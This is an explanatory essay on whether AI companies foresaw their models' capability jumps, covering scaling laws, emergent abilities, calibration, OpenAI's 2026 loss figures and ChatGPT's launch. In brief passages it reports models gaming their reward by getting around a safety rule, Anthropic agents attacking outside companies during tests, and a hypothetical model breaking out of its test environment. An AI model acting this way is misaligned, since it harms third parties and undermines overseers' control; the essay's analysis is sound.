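# Whether AI companies foresaw the capability jumps of their own models

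## What it means to say that a capability jump was foreseen

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a succession of artificial intelligence (AI) models, each usually somewhat better than the last. Occasionally the gain is larger than a previously stated trend implied. This is a capability jump, and the question is whether the company that built the model foresaw it. In the autumn of 2026 the evidence was mixed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* described AI development as moving "much faster than expected", while The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee responding to a colleague's public warning with "It's what we've all been saying."

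These reports conflict less than they seem to. The colleague, Jacob Coxon, had warned more about danger than about speed, and a remark in a group chat doesn't show what people had expected, how many had expected it, how confident they were, or whether any of them could act on it.

### How companies build and measure a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the company trains the model on a very large body of text and computer code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees later techniques as mostly harnessing an intelligence that pretraining has already produced (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

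One of those later techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards it for success. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) lists it among the causes of that year's rapid gains. She adds that more capable models also get better at gaming the reward, for instance by getting around a safety rule when that raises their score.

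Developers track pretraining through the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. To compute it, they run the model on text it has not trained on, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece that came next, and average the results. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score a model.

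Someone who tracks only loss can miss most of the progress in models' capabilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what the company did after pretraining.

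### What insiders see, and which insiders

An unreleased model is one that a company uses or tests internally but has not made available outside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic described one it called "Model 2". Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, according to Mills's sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold.

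Employees can therefore see a new ability months before the public does, and they can see a model's loss earlier too. AI companies usually keep their loss figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted when OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss began falling faster in February 2026. Insiders with access to the figures thus had the first evidence of the faster fall about nine months before outsiders. They probably had it even earlier, because the chart uses release dates and a company can measure a model's loss before releasing it.

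AI companies sometimes let outsiders study their work, but on the company's terms. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Full access would probably not have answered everything, since even Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was accelerating the work, found it "hard to say exactly how much".

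Insiders don't all have the same information, though. At a large company, an employee who sells subscriptions has no need to see the results of a training run, and management can restrict a project to named people. A firm that hides its loss figures from competitors also has a reason to hide them from many of its own staff, since anyone who sees the figures could leak them.

Experience with a company's models varies even among its researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* puts the median researcher's daily use of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) at $2,400 in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. A light user may have had the same access, but a heavy user has watched the agents attempt far more work. News of a breakthrough can also reach some employees before others. When an upgraded model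 began to settle old mathematical questions, the answers arrived one after another in a single Slack thread, according to Pachocki's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Employees who did not follow that thread could have learned of the jump well after those who did.

### Five things that a person can foresee

General improvement is the easiest to foresee. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains why. Loss falls predictably as a model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. The relationship follows a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A company can therefore estimate before training the loss its budget will achieve. Lower loss also tends to go with better average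 performance across many tasks.

The words "on average" matter when someone tries to forecast a score on a specific test. Ganguli and colleagues cite the results of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which random guessing earns 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, reached 60%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the small models would have predicted the largest model's loss correctly but badly underestimated its MMLU score, because the small models' scores were flat.

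A forecast can get a benchmark score right and still mislead about a particular ability in practical use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with data on the tasks that AI agents completed inside OpenAI and Google. He argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than influential forecasts implied. His data are weak evidence of a long-run trend, because they cover a few months of work at companies that chose what to publish. Even so, the gap between test scores and useful work is reason enough to treat forecasts of the two separately.

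Abilities can also appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time when they had fewer than 6 billion parameters. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day because single points vary more than averages. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly.

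Scoring methods may account for part of the effect. Suppose the answer to a sum has three digits and counts as correct only if all three are right, and that the model gets each digit right independently with probability *q*. The expected score is then *q*³, which rises from under 1% to 8% to 80% as *q* rises from 0.20 to 0.43 to 0.93. A forecaster who could measure *q* would see a steadier climb than one who saw only the final scores. But forecasters can do this only for abilities that somebody has thought to test, and Ganguli and colleagues stress that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to supply the right input. In November 2026, Pachocki expected new abilities to appear as OpenAI's loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.7, but he did not know which ones and allowed that the company might not be testing for them.

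A person can be right about an ability and wrong about its date. According to the *Hindustan Times* account of the September crisis, safety researchers had long theorised that AI systems would one day start to improve themselves, but most thought they had years to prepare. A company may also set a date as a goal. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated "research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the goal met. That is some evidence of foresight, but weaker evidence than a correct forecast by an outsider would be, because OpenAI could steer its own work towards the goal and judged the result by its own measurements.

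Consequences are the hardest to predict from a training curve, because they depend on people and arrangements outside the model. They include how many customers will want the model, what some of them will misuse it for, and which security measures will fail. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that made it discuss any subject. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies during tests, after Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Even someone who had forecast the agents' hacking skill exactly could have been unaware of the open connection.

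### Surprisal and calibration

People are rarely certain of what they expect, so a record of what they foresaw needs probabilities. Surprisal uses those probabilities to measure how unexpected an event was. If someone gave an event probability *p* and it happened, its surprisal is −log₂(*p*) bits. An event they thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and a fair coin landing heads has 1. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an event given a 1% probability has about 6.6. A language model's loss is its average surprisal at the next piece of text, though the logarithm may have a different base.

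Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about four in five of the events she gives an 80% chance will happen, and about one in twenty of those she gives 5%. A single event can still be very surprising to her, since events she gives 5% do sometimes happen. A single success also doesn't vindicate someone who predicts a breakthrough every year at 80%. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, including the failed ones, which people seldom volunteer.

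### Three meanings of "the company expected it"

In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 30 think there is an 80% chance that an unreleased model will break out of its test environment within the year, and the other 970 think there is a 5% chance. The average estimate is (30 × 0.80 + 970 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0725, or about 7%. If a model does break out, the surprisal is 0.3 bits for each of the 30, 4.3 bits for each of the 970, and 3.8 bits for the average estimate.

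The thirty had given the event sixteen times the probability their colleagues gave it, which is equivalent to the four-bit difference in surprise. That is a good reason to listen to them next time, but it doesn't prove that they knew more. If the event had not occurred, they would have been more surprised than their colleagues, at 2.3 bits against less than 0.1.

A reporter could now accurately write either that the event shocked this company's researchers or that its employees had expected it all along. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, and *The Irish Times* on a dozen employees across several companies. A group of either size could come entirely from the thirty. The sources may well have spoken for most of their colleagues, but we can't tell from their number alone. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, will also increase the number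 of people who remember expecting the event.

In the first sense, the company's expectation is the average of its staff's beliefs, so this company did not expect the event. But the average gives someone who has tested the unreleased model for a month the same weight as someone who has never seen it. If the thirty are the people with access to the model, 7% badly understates what people at the company had reason to believe.

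In a second sense, a company foresaw a jump if the people who can delay a training run, pay for safeguards or hold back a release expected it. This is the sense that matters most for blame. If those people belong to the 970 rather than the thirty, the warnings existed but did not persuade them. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the safety risks. That describes how executives appeared to their staff, and the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI were by then publicly calling for a slower pace. Official forecasts are also an uncertain guide to what leaders believe. One commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, a post about the company's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), guessed that the forecast was a slightly stale "company line" that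 nobody had yet withdrawn.

Under the third meaning, a company foresaw a jump if its plans allowed for it, whatever its employees believed. Budgets, security measures, staffing and release dates all depend on assumptions about what the next model will be able to do. In the example, the plans may have made no provision for a breakout. If so, the breakout was an organisational surprise, even if thirty employees saw it coming. Just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn, a company can also plan for a jump that its employees do not expect.

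A company is not excused from planning for a breakout just because its staff, on average, think it unlikely. Suppose the breakout would cost $1 billion and a $20 million safeguard would reliably prevent it. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $72.5 million at the staff average of 7.25% and $50 million at the sceptics' 5%. Both figures exceed the price of the safeguard, so all 1,000 employees, including the sceptics, had reason to pay for it.

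A company can plan for abilities that nobody has named. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits, measured partly by loss, and stay below each one until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. A company could keep to such a limit without knowing what its next model would be able to do.

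## From GPT-3 to OpenAI's 2026 loss figures: overall progress was predicted, particular abilities were not

People at OpenAI knew long before Pachocki's post that they could predict a model's loss better than its abilities. In January 2020, four months before the company announced GPT-3, its researchers published a formula for predicting the loss of future language models and warned in the same paper that a smoothly falling loss could hide sudden changes in what the models can do. Later evidence mostly supports both the formula and the warning, although researchers still disagree about how sudden the changes are and whether better measurements would reveal them in advance.

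### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. A model's shape, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly affected its loss. Scale mattered far more: the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power spent on training, which researchers call compute. Given enough text and the best model size for the budget, the loss followed this formula:

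*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

Here *C* is compute in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. *C*₀ is a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days.

The formula gives a loss of 2.11 for 100 petaflop-days of compute and 1.88 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The typical probability, strictly the geometric mean, is therefore e⁻²·¹¹, or about 12%, for the first model and e⁻¹·⁸⁸, or about 15%, for the second. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

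Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their formula would fail. It predicted that loss would fall in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is compute. But their recipe for spending compute increased the training text only slowly, and according to a separate formula they had fitted for data, such slow growth could lower the loss only in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·⁰³. The predicted loss would therefore eventually drop below what the data allowed. The two curves cross near 10,000 petaflop-days, at a loss of about 1.7, though the researchers warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the formula to break down at or before the crossing.

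*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local model of the data, with a slope that can differ between ranges. Anyone who uses such a law to forecast the next AI model assumes that model will fall in the same range as the earlier ones.

### Written before GPT-3 and remembered afterwards

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they expected larger language models to perform better than existing ones. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits this advice with leading to large models such as GPT-3. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. OpenAI was betting that the trend would continue far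 beyond the range its researchers had measured.

The paper is good evidence of what its ten authors expected. The decision to build GPT-3 is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected, since few people would pay for so large a model without expecting the gains to continue. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in both the research and the company's leadership. He guided the scaling study, which Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that he and a group of OpenAI colleagues were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. He and the group left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

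Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had set out the idea in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". But he also remembered that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may well have had the idea by 2017, but the discrepancy shows why a dated paper is better evidence than a recollection. By his own description, the document was not specifically about language models, so it is weak evidence of what he expected of GPT-3.

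GPT-3 did surprise people outside OpenAI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that most observers, himself included, had not expected such a large increase in size to keep improving performance. Yet OpenAI had published its formula months earlier. In this case, the insiders' advantage came more from believing their own graph and having the money to act on it than from secret information.

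Kaplan and colleagues did not claim to foresee particular abilities. Near the end of their paper, they compare a model's loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without revealing the technologies that produce it. Steady gains in loss, they wrote, similarly "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". So before GPT-3 existed, its developers had written that the model would be better, but that they might not know which abilities would improve.

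### Abilities that smaller models do not show

Five of the ten authors, including Kaplan and Amodei, returned to the problem at Anthropic in a 2022 paper with Ganguli and colleagues. The paper cites GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, Gopher's jump on MMLU, and Google models that write computer programs. When the Google models doubled in size from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

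How sudden such a gain looks depends partly on how far apart the models are in size. OpenAI tested GPT-3 at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters but at no size in between, so its addition may have improved steadily across that thirteenfold gap. This explanation works less well for the Google models, which made their gain within a single doubling in size. But their gain was also much smaller, from 6% to 13%, compared with GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80%.

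Ganguli and colleagues also reported a surprising result from their own experiments. They tested language models similar to GPT-3 as recommendation systems, a job for which developers normally use specialised programs, and found that larger models did it increasingly well with very little relevant training data. In another experiment, they gave models descriptions of defendants from a Florida dataset and asked which would reoffend. The researchers thought nobody should use a language model for this purpose, but chose the task to illustrate how a harmful ability can grow unnoticed in a model that its developers built for something else.

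Scaling laws also make investment less risky, because developers can calculate what it will cost to reach a given loss, even if they don't know which tasks will improve. Ganguli and colleagues argued that this predictability drives companies to build large models quickly, even though the consequences of releasing them remain hard to foresee.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the formula *L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*. The constant *c*, which Kaplan's formula lacked, is the loss that would remain however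 much compute a developer used, since no model can predict every token. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small error in the fitted exponent has little effect on the forecast, even over a ten-thousand-fold increase. With the exponent from 2020, ten thousand times the compute lowers the loss by only 37%, and a 10% error in that exponent would shift the predicted loss by about 5%.

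OpenAI then tried to predict a measure closer to what users care about, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered these predictions before training finished, using only information from before training. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot. They were almost as accurate for the other groups, with the main exception of the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

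OpenAI's method could use only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it relied on the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. If the small models never solved a problem, OpenAI had no curve to extend. Yet a larger model's success on such a problem is what we would call a new ability. OpenAI could therefore forecast how an ability would improve if its small models already had it to some degree, but not the arrival of one they lacked.

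GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 unevenly across exams. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. In Advanced Placement calculus, an American high-school exam, the grade rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination or in Advanced Placement English literature, and on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition, it scored 30 out of 150, against GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI attributed the exam performance mainly to pretraining. It had accurately forecast the loss for that stage, but no one could tell from that forecast which exams would improve.

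Extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for one task, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model judges whether accepting a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave the result as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

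The predictions are good but narrow evidence of foresight. OpenAI reported where it had missed, which makes the successes easier to believe. But the company chose what to forecast and published the forecasts only together with the results. It also kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. In the report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models. A public register would make it much easier to tell what the company had expected of each model.

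### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave such jumps their usual name, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can foresee an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. The paper collected many examples from different companies' models.

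Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the researchers' choice of metric accounted for most of the apparent jumps. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by using all-or-nothing scoring.

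All-or-nothing scoring has a stronger effect on longer tasks than on three-digit sums. If a model gets each of ten steps right independently with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success on one step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

While success on a single step rises from 50% to 70%, someone who gives the models a hundred ten-step tasks will see a handful of successes at most, and might conclude that the models can't do them. The next few improvements then raise the score from 11% to 60%. The jump disappears on a logarithmic scale, because if *p* is the success rate on a single step, the logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of *p*. OpenAI used this when it extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval.

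Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right that steady progress can produce a graph with a sudden bend. But the bend still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done correctly. One false step invalidates a ten-step proof, so a user who needs proofs will see the change from 11% to 60% as a new ability. Smooth progress on each step doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Someone who expects 90% success per step will predict a score of 35%, but if the true figure is 95%, the score will be 60%.

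Multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. For example, a model might give the correct option 30% and no other option more than 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the correct option 35% but a wrong one 45%, so it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct answer has gone up. To forecast the score, we would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question.

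*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for forecasters. It used the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models from many developers instead of training a series of small models. A few underlying factors explained most of the differences between the models, and within each model family those factors rose smoothly with compute. Using these factors, the researchers could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. This suggests that a company could foresee many jumps, provided it had thought to test for the ability in question.

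By 2025, researchers had not settled on a standard method for predicting performance on tasks. That year they were still looking for scaling laws for task performance, in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, five years after Kaplan and colleagues had found one for loss.

Meanwhile, companies had found a way to make their models much more capable without changing their pretraining loss. They built reasoning models, which write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in this approach in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully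 smarter than themselves.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. If Pachocki remembers correctly, he and his colleague had good reason to expect a jump more than a year before the public saw one. That reason was an experimental result rather than a scaling law for loss, so an outside forecaster who knew every loss figure at OpenAI in 2023 would still have missed the jump.

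### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. The post links some of OpenAI's loss figures to abilities. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code, Hindustan Times reported. For each loss, the table adds the typical probability that a model gives to the next token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

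| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive use of chains of thought |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (forecast) | 50% to 51% | further transformative abilities, which he does not name |

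The differences in the second column are small. The typical probability rose by only about seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model that began to resolve open mathematical questions. Nobody could have guessed from that increase what the newer model would do. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart.

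OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before these results, which suggests that some of its researchers thought a solution possible. Pachocki writes that it felt "deeply surreal" when the solutions arrived. Someone who had given the event a modest probability each month could still feel that way when it happened. But the post contains no forecast from before the upgrade, so we can't tell what probability he or his colleagues would have given.

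It is also uncertain how much the falling loss had to do with the new abilities. Mowshowitz points out that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so two improvements can coincide without one causing the other. Loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more capable in those three years. The case for a causal link would be much stronger if models from different developers acquired the same abilities at the same loss. But Anthropic has not published its loss figures, so outsiders can't check at what loss Claude Mythos Preview acquired its skill at hacking.

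### Whether "0.68 to 0.7" is a usable forecast

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. The strength of this forecast is its measurable trigger. OpenAI will know when a model reaches 0.7, and so will the public if the company keeps publishing its loss figures. But he gives no probability and no date for reaching that range, and he doesn't say what would count as transformative.

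The forecast can't be scored because it fits both finding and not finding a new ability in a model that reaches 0.69. If nobody notices anything new, a defender could say that the ability is there but hasn't been tested for yet, a possibility Pachocki himself allows for. If someone finds any striking new ability, the forecast will seem to have come true. The forecast also gives no probability, so its surprisal can't be calculated.

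Pachocki could easily make his forecast testable. He could say, for example, that there is a 70% chance that the first OpenAI model with a loss of 0.7 or less will, within three months of its first internal use, solve at least half of a named set of problems of which current models solve fewer than 5%. As it stands, the forecast is more useful as a reason for caution than as a prediction, because it gives OpenAI grounds to prepare broader tests before it trains such a model. Pachocki uses it to argue for common limits on development, although PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no figure for the first limit.

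He lists four weaknesses of the measure. One is that companies train and test their models on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Microsoft got around this in one case by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

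The shared tokenizer was essential because loss is averaged over tokens, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If one tokenizer splits a passage into 300 tokens and another into 270, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well with either could have average losses of 0.90 and 1.00 respectively. The same problem may affect OpenAI's chart, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for the change, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, part of the standstill it shows after GPT-4 is not real. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, but he noted that OpenAI admits its sample of test data is small.

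Pachocki also concedes in the list that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses progress made outside pretraining, especially from chains of thought. Both concessions weaken the forecast, because a company could produce a large jump in ability without its model's loss getting anywhere near 0.7, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning models.

The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. This floor is above zero because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable even in principle, so progress depends on how much of the avoidable loss a model removes. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about 15% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, but half of it if the floor is 0.62. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small step towards the floor might significantly improve quality. Pachocki expects the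 curve to flatten as models approach the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence, which would make loss least useful for predicting the largest jumps.

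## ChatGPT, November 2022: a surprise about demand rather than ability

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free on the web. Within five days it had a million users, far more than almost anyone at the company had guessed. There is little sign, however, that the staff had misjudged what it could do.

### An older model that could now hold a conversation

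OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, that is, training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022. According to Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI had released the series to developers months before the chatbot, though it had not previously announced GPT-3.5 as an update (AIwire, 2022).

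Human trainers wrote example dialogues with help from a model's suggestions. OpenAI mixed these with the data behind InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had already tuned to follow instructions. Trainers then ranked several possible replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to steer the chatbot towards replies that scored well.

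The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the idea for ChatGPT to December 2021 and WebGPT, a tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. GPT-4 was already in development, and some of the team wanted to wait and build the chatbot on that. Anyone working on GPT-4 had therefore seen a better model than the one OpenAI was about to release. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalled that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic". Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, because they saw so much advanced AI every day. That model was presumably GPT-3, since GPT-3.5 had finished training in 2022.

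### What the staff guessed, and how we know

*The Verge* described an internal poll on OpenAI's Slack messaging service. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic on a betting pool among employees. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) repeats a New York Times report of what president Greg Brockman told staff the day before the launch. Willison (2025) reproduces the announcement that chief executive Sam Altman posted on launch day.

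| Expectation | Made | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Slack poll: mostly 10,000 to 50,000 users, with one suggestion of a million | before the launch | December 2024, from interviews with the team |
| Betting pool on users in the first week: highest guess 100,000 | around the launch | November 2023, from one employee |
| Brockman: "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" | 29 November 2022 | December 2023, in a newspaper report |
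| Altman: language interfaces "are going to be a big deal, i think" | 30 November 2022 | the same day, by Altman |

Only Altman's post was public at the time, and it contains no number. In it he expressed confidence in talking to computers generally but described ChatGPT as an early demo. Outsiders know of the other three expectations only from accounts published a year or more later.

The usage figures also vary in reliability. Brockman announced on Twitter at the time that ChatGPT had reached a million users. Two months after the launch, it had more than 30 million, according to two people with knowledge of the figures cited in the *Khaleej Times* article. The often-repeated figure of 100 million in January 2023 is less certain. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributes it to "some estimates". In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*,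 Willison trusted the insiders' number more because the larger one came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

The fairest comparison uses ChatGPT's first five days, since the betting pool covered only a week and the poll may have covered a similarly short period. ChatGPT gained a million users in those five days, which was 20 to 100 times the usual guess in the poll and ten times the highest bet in the pool.

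In one account a colleague suggested a million, while in the other nobody went above 100,000. These may have been separate contests, or somebody may have misremembered. The recollections still deserve more trust than most, because hindsight bias can't explain why these employees remember failing to foresee the success. But they also had a reason to exaggerate their surprise, since an accidental hit makes a good story and excuses a company for being unready.

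However, OpenAI's conduct supports what they remember. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told *The Verge* that he would not have released it just before a holiday week if he had known it would be a big deal. Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours. A company that expected a million users in a week would probably have arranged more computing power or limited sign-ups.

We can't calculate how surprising the first million users were to a typical employee, because that requires the probability the employee gave to reaching a million, not just their best guess. Someone who guessed 30,000 might have given a million a 10% chance (a surprisal of 3.3 bits) or a 0.1% chance (10 bits). The colleagues who called the suggestion of a million wildly optimistic were probably closer to 0.1%.

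Some people at OpenAI expected at least a modest success. John Schulman, a co-founder who pushed with Altman for an early release, told Heaven a few months later that he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, though not such mainstream popularity. Other colleagues worried that competitors would release chatbots first, which implies they expected some public interest. Yet Altman and others had shelved the chatbot that autumn to focus on more specialised tools. They revived it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that Willison quotes.

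### Why people who knew the model misjudged its audience

The low guesses were reasonable on the evidence OpenAI had. It had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped that summer. In November, Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days of criticism over the false research it produced.

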